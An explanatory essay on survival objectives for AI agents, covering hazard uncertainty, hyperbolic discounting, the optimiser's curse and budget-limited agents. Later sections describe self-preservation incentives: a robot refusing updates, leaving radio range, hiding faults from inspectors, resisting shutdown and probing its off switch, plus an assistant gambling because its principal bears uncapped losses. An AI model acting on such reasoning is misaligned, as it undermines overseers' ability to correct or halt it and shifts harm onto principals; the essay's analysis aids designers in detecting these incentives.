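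A programmer can easily produce the averaged log by accident. Suppose a simulator picks one of the two hazards at the start of each episode, and the reward code gives the log of the survival probability under that hazard as the reward on each of the 100 days. Over many episodes the average total is −1.010, and the training program learns to choose A. If the same simulator instead kills the robot at the chosen rate and gives 1 point for reaching day 100, the average is 0.566 and the program learns to choose B. To get the right answer from a log reward, the code has to calculate the probability from the information available to the robot, including how many days it has lasted, and not from the hazard the simulator picked. Yoshida notes that his derivation allows this, since it also works if the survival probability depends on the agent's observations instead of the true state.

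### Learning from having survived

After t days at site B, Bayes' rule gives a surviving robot the belief

$$P(\text{B is safe}\mid\text{alive after } t\text{ days})=\frac{1}{1+0.98^{\,t}}$$

A robot is certain to survive t days at a safe site and has a 0.98^t chance of surviving t days at a dangerous one, so surviving a long time is evidence that the site is safe.

| Days survived | Probability that B is safe | B's hazard for the next day | Chance of lasting this long at B | Chance of lasting this long at A |
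|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.90% | 0.909 | 0.904 |
| 50 | 0.73 | 0.53% | 0.682 | 0.605 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.23% | 0.566 | 0.366 |
| 200 | 0.98 | 0.03% | 0.509 | 0.134 |

Ten safe days raise the belief that the robot is at the safer site only from 50 to 55 per cent, because even at the dangerous site a robot has an 82 per cent chance of surviving that long.

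In this example, the robot cannot make use of what it learns. Its estimate of the hazard can only fall while it survives, so it never has a reason to leave B for A. If the bank is unstable, the only other evidence it can receive is its own destruction. Its survival probability would still be 0.566 if it learned nothing and stayed at B. Learning becomes useful when there is evidence short of destruction, such as a near miss, or when other robots are present. A single loss at B would prove that the hazard is 2 per cent, since a safe site never destroys a robot, and the principal could then move the survivors to A.

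A robot can also infer too much from having survived. Surviving fifty days in the shed gives it no evidence about the danger at the mudbank. Surviving fifty dry days at the bank gives it little evidence about the danger when the river floods, and if its joints are wearing out, its hazard is rising while the formula's estimate falls. The model with two constant hazards doesn't allow for floods or wear, so the robot would become more confident in both cases.

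### Uncertain hazards and discounting

The same averaging gives a reason to discount future rewards. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considered someone who is waiting for a reward that may never arrive. If the danger has a known, constant rate λ, the reward is worth its size times e^(−λt), the probability that nothing has gone wrong by time t. This is ordinary exponential discounting, with γ = e^(−λ). (A rate of 0.01 a day corresponds to a daily hazard of 0.995 per cent, close enough to treat as 1 per cent.) If the rate is uncertain, with probability density p(λ), the discount is the average

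$$s(t)=\int_0^\infty p(\lambda)\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda$$

Sozou showed that if p is an exponential distribution with mean k, the integral equals 1/(1 + kt). Psychologists call this shape hyperbolic, and had already found that it describes the choices of people, pigeons and rats better than a constant rate does. The table compares three beliefs about the rate, each with an average of 0.01 a day.

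| Belief about the rate | s(t) | 1 day | 10 days | 100 days | 1,000 days |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Known to be 0.01 | e^(−0.01t) | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.368 | 0.00005 |
| Uniform between 0 and 0.02 | (1 − e^(−0.02t))/(0.02t) | 0.990 | 0.906 | 0.432 | 0.050 |
| Exponential with mean 0.01 | 1/(1 + 0.01t) | 0.990 | 0.909 | 0.500 | 0.091 |

The beliefs give the same probability of surviving one day but vastly different probabilities of surviving 1,000 days, because the hazard is low in nearly all the histories in which anyone survives that long.

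*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) brought the idea into reinforcement learning. It starts from the fact that an agent that discounts by γ in a safe world gives every policy the same value as an agent that doesn't discount but has a probability 1 − γ of dying at each step. The sampling robot's γ of 0.95 is therefore equivalent to an extra 5 per cent daily chance that the job ends. A designer who picked 0.95 to allow for accidents and also simulates the accidents has counted them twice.

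Choosing a single γ amounts to claiming that this background hazard is known exactly. Fedus and colleagues wanted agents without that certainty, but standard learning algorithms rely on a recursion that holds only for exponential discounting: the value of a state is the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state. Their solution uses the identity

$$\frac{1}{1+kt}=\int_0^1 w(\gamma)\,\gamma^t\,d\gamma,\qquad w(\gamma)=\frac1k\,\gamma^{1/k-1}$$

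The agent uses the standard method to learn action values for each of several discount factors, then adds them up using the weights w(γ). The sum approximates the value under hyperbolic discounting. Changing the belief about the hazard changes the weights.

The test environment, Pathworld, offers the agent one choice among several paths. Path i is i² steps long and ends with a reward of i. The agent trains without danger, using the hyperbolic discount. In the test, each episode draws a hidden hazard rate from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05, and the agent may die on the way. The true value of path i is therefore i/(1 + 0.05i²), which is highest for paths 4 and 5, at 2.22 each. An agent that took the rate to be exactly 0.05 would choose path 3, worth 2.07.

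When the agent's belief matched the true distribution, its estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.57 for the best single discount factor. An agent using that discount factor could still pick the right path, but its estimates for the other paths were wrong, which would matter only if it had to choose among them.

The results with mistaken beliefs only partly support Fedus and colleagues' conclusion that hyperbolic discounting remains preferable when the agent has the wrong k. With k at half its true value, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.81, worse than that of the best single γ, and with k at twice its true value it was 0.49, only a little better. When the true hazard came from a uniform distribution, the error was 0.24 for the hyperbolic agent and 0.27 for the best single γ. A well-chosen γ does about as well as a roughly correct belief about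 the hazard, but a badly chosen one does much worse (γ = 0.99 had an error of 4.0).

They also tried the method on Atari video games, where it improved on Rainbow, a strong standard agent, in 14 of 19 games. To find out why, they built a version that learned values for many discount factors but still acted on only one. It did nearly as well, so the improvement seems to come from the extra learning task. The games contain hardly any uncertain hazards, so they offer little evidence about them.

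Fedus and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limitation for a survival objective, which is that their hazard is the same whatever the agent does. The robot's hazard depends on whether it goes to the ridge or the marsh. A discount function can express the chance that the principal loses funding and ends the project, but it can't give the robot a reason to avoid mud. That reason has to come from hazards attached to places and actions, and the robot then has to keep a separate belief about each hazard.

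#### Whether a survivor changes its mind

Hyperbolic discounting is often called inconsistent. With k = 0.2, a robot offered 100 samples today or 110 tomorrow takes the 100, because tomorrow's samples are worth 110/1.2, or about 92. If it is offered 100 samples on day 30 or 110 on day 31, it prefers to wait, since 110/7.2 exceeds 100/7. The worry is that when day 30 arrives, the robot will face the first choice again and take the 100.

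Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, note that Sozou's model predicts the opposite. When the robot reaches day 30, its expected hazard rate has fallen from 0.2 to about 0.029. Its chance of lasting one more day is 0.97, and the 110 samples are now worth 107, so it still waits. Dasgupta and Maskin use an example from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, in which someone decides in February to prepare a tax return on 1 April, when it would take seven hours, instead of on 15 April, when it would take eight. In practice people tend to put it off as April approaches. A person who discounted only because the task might disappear would become more determined to do it on time, because the task would still be there after two months. Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that the literature uses "hyperbolic discounting" for both greater patience in choices about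 the distant future and a change of mind as the date approaches. Uncertain hazards explain only the greater patience. They trace the change of mind to uncertainty about when a reward will arrive.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) states a theorem that seems to conflict with this, that exponential discounting is the only temporally consistent kind. The theorem applies to an agent that always uses the same function of the delay from the present. On day 30, such a robot ignores the 30 days it has survived, returns to its original belief and takes the 100 samples. A robot that keeps its record of survival remains temporally consistent.

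The agents that Fedus and colleagues built do forget, because their policy depends on the state of the environment and not on the time elapsed. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, corrected this for continuous time. They describe the belief about the hazard rate by a gamma distribution with parameters α₀ and β₀, a flexible family that includes Sozou's exponential case at α₀ = 1. Surviving for a time t changes β₀ to β₀ + t and leaves α₀ alone, so the expected hazard becomes

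$$\frac{\alpha_0}{\beta_0+t}$$

With α₀ = 1 and β₀ = 100 days, the robot starts with an expected hazard of 1 per cent a day, which halves after 100 days and falls to a tenth of its initial value after 900. The value function weights a reward at a later time τ by s(τ)/s(t), the probability of surviving to τ given survival to t. Both the value and the best policy then depend on the time.

Schultheis and colleagues also prove that the value is infinite when α₀ is 1 or less, which includes Sozou's original hyperbola, where α₀ is exactly 1. Site B shows why. There is a one-in-two chance that the hazard there is 0 and the robot never stops, so its expected number of days in operation is infinite. This would still be true if the chance were one in a million. A robot that maximised its expected days in operation without discounting would therefore leave A, with its 100 expected days, for any site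 that had some chance of being perfectly safe. A finite horizon or an ordinary discount factor prevents this. Discounting also shrinks the effect of ambiguity, so that at γ = 0.95, A is worth 16.8 expected discounted days and B 17.2.

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, extend time-dependent policies to deep reinforcement learning and report better results than the static method on Atari games. For tasks without a fixed end, their agent follows the chosen discount function up to a planning horizon and then switches to an exponential one, and they prove a limit on the resulting loss. The comparison is good evidence that an agent with a hyperbolic discount should keep track of time. It does not show whether such an agent is safer around real and unknown dangers, because the games do not contain any.

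### The optimiser's curse

So far the probabilities have been uncertain but unbiased, because the designer gave B's two hazards the right odds. Choosing the highest of many estimates introduces a bias even if each estimate is unbiased. Suppose the robot has ten plans for crossing the delta, each with a true survival probability of 0.90. The designer tests them in a simulator and gets independent estimates with a standard error of 0.03. The robot picks the plan with the highest estimate. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of ten estimates is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the chosen plan's estimated survival probability averages 0.90 + 1.54 × 0.03, or about 0.946. With 100 plans, it averages about 0.975.

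Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named the effect and showed that a decision-maker who trusts such estimates should expect to be disappointed. With three equally good options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard errors. It declines if one option is clearly better than the others, since that option then tends to be chosen for its true value rather than for an error in its estimate. The decline is slower than they first reported because their simulation contained an error, as Smith and Winkler (2007) explained in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. When the true values lie one standard error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard errors, not 0.22, even though the decision-maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time.

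*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the curse lies in the estimate of the value and that the choice itself need not be a mistake. If the robot must use one of the ten plans, picking the apparent winner does no harm, because all ten have the same true survival probability of 0.90. The estimate of 0.946 does harm when someone uses it for another decision. Suppose there is also a well-tested route with a survival probability known to be 0.93. At least one of the ten plans will appear to beat it about 82 per cent of the time, and the robot will then take a 0.90 plan instead. Or suppose the principal will approve ten crossings if the robot is more likely than not to survive them all. At 0.946 per crossing, the chance appears to be 0.57, but it is really 0.35.

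The same bias affects a robot that plans to make choices later. The blog post describes its author's earlier work with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu on decision trees, in which a decision-maker first learns which situation they are in and then picks the option that looks better. Averaging the estimates for the chosen options over all the situations overstates the value of the tree. A robot that values the next step by assuming it will then take the best-looking action repeats this error at every step.

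#### Shrinking the estimates

The remedy in both papers is Bayesian. Before looking at the estimates, the designer states how the true values of such plans are likely to vary, for example around a mean m with standard deviation τ. If both the true values and the errors are normally distributed, and a plan's estimate V has standard error σ, the corrected value is

$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(V-m)$$

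The formula moves every estimate towards m, and moves noisier estimates further. With m = 0.90 and τ = 0.02, the fraction is 0.31 for a standard error of 0.03, and the winner's estimate falls from 0.946 to 0.914. This is still above the true value of 0.90 because a designer who expects plans to differ by 0.02 will attribute part of the winner's high estimate to a real difference. If the designer knew that all the plans were equally good, τ would be 0 and the corrected estimate would be 0.90.

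The designer can also estimate τ from the results, as in a hierarchical Bayesian model. Real differences between plans add to the spread caused by error. If ten estimates with a standard error of 0.03 have a spread of about 0.03, error alone can account for it, and τ is probably small. Ten plans are too few to estimate τ well, but using even a rough value is better than leaving the ranking uncorrected, which implicitly treats τ as infinite.

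When the standard errors differ, shrinking the estimates can change which plan the robot should choose. For example, a barely tested plan might have an estimate of 0.95 with a standard error of 0.04, and a well-tested plan an estimate of 0.93 with a standard error of 0.01. With the same prior, their corrected values are 0.910 and 0.924, so the robot should choose the well-tested plan. If the standard errors are all equal, shrinking keeps the ranking the same and only makes the robot's expectations more modest.

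If the prior is right, the correction removes the bias however the robot chooses, because each corrected value is the average true survival probability of plans with that estimate. But if the designer takes m from the records of past missions, and lost robots left no records, m is too high and shrinking moves every plan's estimate towards the wrong number. Shrinking the estimates towards their common average also doesn't remove an error they all share. For example, a simulator without floods might add 0.05 to the estimate for each of the ten plans, and the corrected values would still include that 0.05.

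A wrong standard error may be worse still when the robot invents its own plans. Suppose it tries thousands of plans, and one exploits a fault in the simulator that lets the robot survive 99 per cent of the time there. Repeated runs will give similar results, so the standard error might be only 0.005. The formula then reduces 0.99 to 0.985, and the robot chooses that plan. The formula treats the error as random noise, but a search for the highest score tends to select plans that benefit from systematic errors. More runs in the same simulator would only make the standard error smaller, though a test somewhere else might expose the fault.

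Shrinking also produces a single number for each plan, which is enough only for a single step. The best possible estimate of daily survival at site B is still 0.99, and raising it to the hundredth power still gives 0.366. To get 0.566, the designer has to calculate hundred-day survival separately under each of the two possible hazards, then average the results.

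## Allowing for an agent that stops when its resources run out

The hazard at the mudbank doesn't depend on how well the robot does its job. But many agents stop when they run out of a resource they also earn, as a trading program does when it has lost its capital. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) worked out that if such an agent maximises its expected total reward, it gambles in some situations and gives up reward for safety in others, even though its designer never specified an attitude to risk.

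### A budget that rewards raise and lower

In their model, the agent starts with a budget b, and each reward R raises or lowers it. The agent can't lose more than it has, so it counts a reward of max(−b, R), and it stops for good when the budget reaches zero. It knows the probability of every outcome. Its horizon is the number of rounds after which the task ends in any case. The value of holding budget b at round t is then

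$$v_t(b)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(-b,R)\big]}_{\text{limited liability}}+\underbrace{\sum_{b'>0}P(b'\mid b)\,v_{t+1}(b')}_{\text{survival}}$$

where b′ is the budget after the round.

The limited-liability part takes its name from companies whose shareholders can lose only what they invested. A coin flip that wins or loses 10 with equal probability is worth 0 on average to an agent with a budget of 10 or more. To an agent with a budget of 1, it is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1, or 4.5, because that agent can lose only 1. The survival part lowers the gamble's value. If an agent that survives this round can expect another 100 in later rewards, a flip that empties its budget half the time reduces those expected rewards by 50.

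In the paper's main example, an assistant helps a person with a complex problem. The budget is the person's accumulated satisfaction, and the person ends the conversation when the budget reaches zero. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer, or give an extreme, deeply detailed one.

| Response | Possible rewards | Expected reward | Capped value at budget 10 | Chance of ending the conversation at budget 10 |
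|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ask for detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 | 10% |
| Extreme answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 | 5% |

A principal who bears every loss in full would choose the moderate answer. But with a budget of 10 and one round left, the assistant chooses the extreme answer, which it values at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10, or 9. If that answer goes badly wrong, the assistant counts a loss of 10 and the principal bears the other 90.

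This can happen even when the assistant isn't close to ruin. In the last round, the extreme answer is worth 9.5 − 0.05b for a budget b of up to 100, while the moderate answer is worth 7 once the budget reaches 20. The two are equal at a budget of 50, so an assistant with less than that gives the extreme answer. The last round is also worth less to an assistant with a larger budget, because it has more to lose. The round is worth 9 at a budget of 10 but only 7 at a budget of 50.

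### How the horizon changes the choice

With many rounds left, the same assistant at the same budget asks for more detail. Ten questions raise its budget from 10 to 20 without danger, while one successful extreme answer does so in a single round. Asking questions takes nine more rounds, and an assistant with a comfortable budget could earn about 7 in each, or 63 in total. The extreme answer has an expected loss of 5 per cent of all future rewards, or about 0.35 per round, which exceeds 63 after 180 rounds. This estimate is rough, but it fits the policies that Jarne Ornia and colleagues computed, in which the agent stops choosing the risky action at a horizon between 100 and 200 rounds.

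Their theorems give conditions under which each tendency is sure to win. If the budget is large enough, the agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it chooses by expected reward alone. The proof uses a budget that could absorb the worst possible loss in every remaining round, which for the assistant is 100 times the number of rounds. (One sentence in the paper has large budgets encouraging risk aversion, which contradicts this result.)

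For caution, the first condition concerns the next round. Let β be the safest action's advantage in the probability of surviving that round, and ε the most reward the agent gives up in the round by choosing it. Let v̄ and v̲ be the highest and lowest values of the future to an agent that survives. The agent chooses the safest action if

$$\beta\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon+\bar v-\underline v}{\bar v}$$

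If the future is worth between 960 and 1,000, depending on the budget, and the safest action gives up 8 in reward, an advantage of 4.8 percentage points is enough. As the horizon grows, v̄ grows with it, but the gap between v̄ and v̲ may stay about the same, since an agent with a small budget needs only a limited number of rounds to build it up. The necessary advantage then shrinks towards zero, and the agent gives up reward for tiny gains in safety.

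A second condition covers survival to the end of the task. The capped rewards along any path to ruin add up to exactly −b, so with a budget of 40, raising the chance of survival by 10 percentage points reduces the expected loss from ruin by 4. The safer action is at least as good if this reduction is at least as large as the probability-weighted reward the agent gives up in the histories it survives.

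The condition for gambling ignores the size of losses and compares only the gains, weighted by their probabilities. The weighted gains are 9.5 for the extreme answer and 9 for the moderate one. In the last round, an agent with a small budget b is sure to choose the action with the larger weighted gain if the difference is at least b. For the assistant, this guarantees the extreme answer only up to a budget of 0.5, but direct calculation shows that it chooses the extreme answer up to a budget of 50. A designer can use the theorems to see whether the agent is pushed towards gambling or caution, but has to solve the particular problem to find the budget at which its behaviour changes.

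Jarne Ornia and colleagues worked backwards from the last round to solve three such problems: the assistant, a random problem with ten actions, and a gambler's problem. In the random problem, the actions had expected rewards from −12.02 to 8.11. With short horizons and low budgets, the agent did better than 8.11 a round by its own capped count. With longer horizons it fell below that figure because it chose safer actions with lower rewards.

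In the gambler's problem, the agent can take 1 for certain or flip the coin that pays or costs 10. The certain payment is safer and better on average, so an agent that paid its own debts would never flip. But with a budget of 1 and three rounds, the best policy under the cap starts with the coin. Its expected final budget is 6.875, compared with 6.5 if the agent takes the certain payment first and plays as well as possible afterwards. If the principal pays whatever the agent can't, the principal gains an average of 0.25 over the three rounds under this policy, but would gain 3 if the agent took the certain payment each time. With ten rounds, the best policy under the cap starts with the certain payment.

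They also tested five language models on this game. Told to take as much time as they needed, the three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the coin in the three-round game and the certain payment in the ten-round game. When told to answer quickly, they chose the certain payment in the short game too, as did the two models without extended reasoning. This is thin evidence, as the paper acknowledges. The models were told to maximise expected returns, but not who would pay the rest of a loss of 10. The results show that models from early 2025 could find the loophole in a small calculation, but not whether a deployed model would act on one.

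### Bold play and hungry birds

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a gambler with a similar problem in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965). The gambler wants to reach a goal and wins each bet with a probability below one half. If f is the gambler's fortune as a fraction of the goal, always staking the smaller of f and 1 − f gives the best chance of reaching it, as *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* recounts. Dubins and Savage called this strategy bold play. A gambler who has 25 coins, needs 100 and wins 40 per cent of bets has to win twice in a row, and so succeeds 16 per cent of the time. Betting one coin at a time gives the same gambler less than one chance in a trillion, because losses are more likely to outnumber wins over many bets. Bold play can stop being optimal if the casino limits the stake or if the chance of winning depends on the gambler's fortune.

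Thomas Caraco and colleagues found a related pattern in birds. They offered yellow-eyed juncos one feeder that always gave the same number of seeds and another that varied around the same average. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* reports that the birds preferred the steady feeder when they had plenty of energy and the variable one when they were short of it. Stephens formalised this in 1981 as the energy-budget rule. Suppose a bird needs 100 seeds to survive the night and the total it collects is roughly normally distributed.

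| Expected seeds by dusk | Chance of surviving with the steady feeder (standard deviation 5) | Chance of surviving with the variable feeder (standard deviation 20) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 110 | 98% | 69% |
| 90 | 2% | 31% |

Despite an extensive literature, the evidence that animals follow the rule is weak, according to *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings*. *Risk-sensitive foraging does not explain condition-dependent choices in settling reef fish larvae* notes that more sophisticated versions of the rule fit the data better. In one version, the animal becomes indifferent to risk again when its energy is very low or very high. The rats in *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* avoided variable food when the next patch was close. When it was far away, which made food scarcer, they spent equal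 time on variable and constant food, so scarcity made them tolerate risk but not prefer it.

Whether or not birds follow the rule, it separates two reasons for gambling. The hungry junco gambles to survive, since the steady feeder would almost certainly leave it to starve. The assistant could survive for certain by asking a question, but it gambles because the last round is nearly over and it would lose little if it were ruined. Somebody who saw only the gambling couldn't tell which reason was behind it. The reason matters because if the designer gave more weight to survival, an agent like the junco would gamble more readily and the assistant would gamble less.

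### When the agent doesn't know the odds

Unlike these agents, which all know their odds, the agent in *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) has to learn them. In an ordinary bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent chooses repeatedly among "arms" whose average rewards it doesn't know. It can try each arm many times at first, and its regret, the shortfall compared with always using the best arm, then grows much more slowly than the number of rounds. In the survival version, play stops once the agent has lost its starting budget. One of the paper's examples is a clinical trial that has to stop if patients do too badly, where an ethics committee might set the limit in advance.

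Riou and colleagues proved that no policy can make regret grow more slowly than the number of rounds in every instance of the survival problem. To see why, suppose an agent has a budget of 1 and two arms, each of which adds 1 to the budget or takes 1 away. One arm wins 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and the agent doesn't know which is which. If it knew, it would have an 89 per cent chance of never running out. If it has to pick the first arm at random, that chance is at most 49 per cent, even if it learns which arm is better straight afterwards. This drop of 40 percentage points means that it loses, on average, a fixed share of all later rewards, however many rounds there are. Always starting with the left arm doesn't solve the problem, because that policy does terribly in instances where the right arm is better.

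They therefore look for Pareto-optimal policies. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better in one instance without doing worse in another. They derive a lower bound on the probability of ruin, construct policies that match it, and build their final policy from those. In its early rounds, such an agent has to use arms that already look good and leave most of its exploration until it has enough resources to survive a bad run. But many policies are Pareto-optimal, so the criterion alone isn't enough to choose one. A designer who can say how likely each arm is to be the better one can choose by expected value, which means putting the uncertainty in the agent's beliefs. The resource limit makes those initial beliefs unusually important, because the agent may run out of resources before it can correct them.

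### Correcting the mismatch with the principal

A larger penalty for leaving someone very dissatisfied doesn't change the assistant's extreme answer, because at a budget of 10 the assistant counts a reward of −100 as −10 and would count −1,000 the same way. Jarne Ornia and colleagues assume that the principal can change the rewards for outcomes but can't reward actions directly. They prove that a bonus can rule out a bad outcome if some alternative action shares no outcomes with the risky one. Asking for detail is such an alternative, since it always gets a neutral response. In the last round at a budget of 10, a bonus of more than 8 for a neutral response makes the assistant ask for detail.

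The drawback is that the assistant asks a question when the principal wanted the moderate answer. The moderate and extreme answers have the same good outcome, so a bonus for satisfying the person helps both, and helps the extreme answer slightly more. To make the assistant prefer the moderate answer by changing rewards for outcomes, the principal would have to give it a positive reward for leaving the person dissatisfied.

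A survival term has the same defect here. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) adds a weight λ to the objective that sets how strongly the agent avoids ruin. In a simple version, the assistant gets a bonus of λ if it finishes the last round with its budget above zero. The extreme answer is then worth 9 + 0.95λ, the moderate one 8 + 0.9λ, and the question 1 + λ. The assistant switches from the extreme answer to the question once λ exceeds 160, and no positive λ makes it give the moderate answer.

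If the designer controls how the training program records rewards, a better remedy is to count losses in full, even when they exceed the agent's remaining budget. If the program records the full −100 when the conversation ends, the three responses are again worth 1, 7 and 4.5, and the assistant gives the moderate answer. Jarne Ornia and colleagues write the principal's utility this way, but treat the cap on the agent's losses as fixed. The cap is fixed for an agent whose objective really is the money in its account, but for most agents it is a choice in the code, which the designer should check before adding bonuses.

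Counting losses in full removes the limited liability but keeps the caution that comes from the survival part of the objective. That caution suits a principal who would also lose all future reward when the agent stops. If the principal can easily restart the agent with a new budget, the agent is too cautious, because it gives up reward to protect something the principal could replace.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues consider a different mismatch, in which the principal cares about a longer period than the agent plans for. Extending the agent's horizon makes it safer when its budget is low. The number of extra rounds needed is roughly proportional to the value of the agent's position divided by the safer action's advantage in survival probability, so halving that advantage roughly doubles the extension. Planning further ahead takes more computation, and too long a horizon makes the agent too cautious.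 If the task has a fixed end, the agent also starts gambling again as the end approaches. A designer could prevent this by having the agent always plan 200 rounds ahead, even on the last day.

### Agents that have to earn their running costs

A few developers have built agents whose budget is real money. The cryptocurrency publication Bankless describes Automaton, an open-source template from Conway Research, as an agent that monitors its wallet, cuts back when the balance is low and stops when it reaches zero. Bankless explains the design but gives no evidence that such an agent can support itself.

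In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six language-model agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks and counted an exhausted budget as death. The starting balance was 600 dollars. No agent earned enough to keep going, and from 9 May the researchers paid a basic income of 15 dollars a day. One early agent had used up most of its daily budget by waking every five minutes and going back to sleep. On day 85, a stranger paid 5 dollars for a book of essays that one agent had compiled and published, the first income any agent earned outside an assigned task.

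Running costs put an agent in the hungry junco's position, because doing nothing is no longer safe. Suppose an agent has 600 dollars, spends 15 a day and earns 5 a day from steady work. Its money will run out after 60 days. To last a year it needs 3,650 dollars, so a bet with a 10 per cent chance of turning 600 dollars into 4,200 improves its prospects, even though the bet loses money on average. Masumori and colleagues saw nothing so drastic in their agents, which saved, waited and changed strategy, and did not try to seize resources or escape containment. But people monitored the agents and could halt them, and partway through the deployment the researchers removed an instruction not to pursue self-preservation, so the results are weak evidence about how such agents behave when their money is running out.

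Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define a self-funding agent as one whose expected revenue at least covers its costs for model calls, tools, computing, transactions and failed attempts. They know of no fully independent agent, though partial examples such as the chatbot Truth Terminal hold their own cryptocurrency. To survive, an agent needs both an average profit and a reserve. If its balance goes up or down by 1 each day with equal probability, it is certain to run out eventually, whatever it starts with. If the chance of an increase is 55 per cent and the agent starts with 10, it still has a 13 per cent chance of ever running out.

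These agents' losses really are capped, and somebody else pays the rest. Qu and colleagues warn that giving such an agent legal personality could let its developers use it to shield themselves from liability. They suggest that the law could require the agent to post a bond or carry insurance, allow courts to seize its funds, and keep some liability with the people who deploy it or profit from it. In the assistant's last round, adding a bond of more than 40 to the budget of 10 would make the moderate answer the better choice, provided the assistant counts the bond as its own loss. An agent close to ruin can't afford to post a bond, so the requirement has to apply before the agent starts work.

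## Checking what a survival term gives the agent reason to do

The assistant's last-round gamble follows from its rewards, so a designer could find it by hand before training anything. The same kind of check works for a survival term. The designer lists the events that would end the agent, using the definition of survival in the code, then the actions that would make each event less likely, and then how much reward the agent would lose by taking each action. For the sampling robot, the list might begin like this.

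| Event that ends the robot | Action that makes it less likely | What the action costs the robot |
|---|---|---|
| A flood sweeps it away | Work on higher ground | Some samples |
| Its battery runs flat far from the shed | Turn back early | Some samples |
| The principal switches it off | Drive out of radio range | Samples it can't transmit |
| The principal installs new software (if that counts as death) | Refuse the update | Better navigation |
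| An inspector finds a fault and scraps it | Hide the fault | Almost nothing |

The principal would welcome the first two actions and object to the other three. The survival term applies equally to all five, since the robot loses the same reward whether a flood or its principal ends its operation. The list therefore has to include actions that nobody intends the robot to take, and the last column has to be filled in from the code. Hiding a fault loses the robot almost no reward, because the reward counts samples and days in operation, and neither depends on honesty.

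### When resistance pays

Suppose the principal is about to shut the agent down. Shutdown would cost the agent a survival bonus b and unfinished work worth W. The agent can resist at a cost of c, which it pays whether or not it succeeds, and it succeeds with probability q. If it complies, it gives up b and W. If it resists, it can expect q(b + W) − c. An agent that maximises its expected reward therefore resists when

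$$(b+W)\,q>c$$

With q = 0.3 and c = 2, the agent resists once its stake, b + W, is above about 6.7.

| Bonus b | Unfinished work W | (b + W)q | Choice at c = 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1.5 | Complies |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | Resists |
| 0 | 10 | 3 | Resists |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | Resists |

Deleting the bonus isn't enough to prevent resistance, because the agent in the third row has no bonus and still resists. The fourth row shows why testing only an idle agent can mislead a designer. With a bonus of 5, the agent complies when idle but resists halfway through a job.

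For the sampling robot on the ridge, W is the 33.6 discounted samples it can still expect to collect, and a survival term of λ a day adds 16.8λ. If resisting means losing two samples, the robot with no survival term resists whenever its chance of success is above 6 per cent. With λ = 1 the threshold drops to 4 per cent, but most of the robot's reason to resist still comes from the samples it expects to collect.

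But the two parts of the stake respond differently to changes in the job. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists cases in which continued operation has no value to an agent: it may have finished its task, or another system may take over. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* bases its case for self-preservation on the claim that an advanced AI will probably be the best entity to achieve its own goals. Suppose instead that a replacement robot would complete 40 per cent of the unfinished work, and that the first robot's reward counts samples no matter which robot collects them. The robot in the third row then loses only 6 by shutting down, and it complies because 0.3 × 6 is less than 2. A replacement cannot collect a bonus for the first robot's own operation, so a designer who adds such a bonus can no longer rely on a replacement to keep the loss from shutdown small.

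The value of q also matters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that resistance requires a policy that acts on the incentive in the model and some action that affects the shutdown. If the agent knows it has no such action, q is 0 and it complies at any stake. If it is unsure whether it has one, it may have a reason to find out. Suppose the stake is 5 and the agent thinks q is equally likely to be 0 or 0.6. The average is 0.3, so it complies. If it could learn the true value beforehand, it would resist in half the cases, gaining 0.6 × 5 − 2 = 1 in each. The information is therefore worth 0.5 to it, and it will probe its off switch if probing lowers its expected payoff by less than that. A designer who checks only the final decision would miss this incentive to probe.

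### Why maximising a probability never finishes

Yoshida's objective is the probability of surviving to a horizon. An agent with any doubt about the world can never bring that probability to 1, so it always has room to raise it. Going from 0.999 to 0.9999 still gains 0.0009. If the objective contains nothing else, the agent has no better use for its time, its money or anyone else's property than to obtain that gain, and then the next 0.00009. Taking the logarithm doesn't help, because near 1 the logarithm of a probability changes by almost as much as the probability itself.

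An agent that values survival stops putting resources into protection only when they are worth more to it elsewhere. Suppose survival is worth 1,000 to an agent, and each layer of protection uses resources worth 2 and cuts the remaining chance of failure to a tenth.

| Survival probability | Gain from the extra layer | Worth buying at a cost of 2? |
|---|---:|---|
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 90 | Yes |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 9 | Yes |
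| 0.999 to 0.9999 | 0.9 | No |

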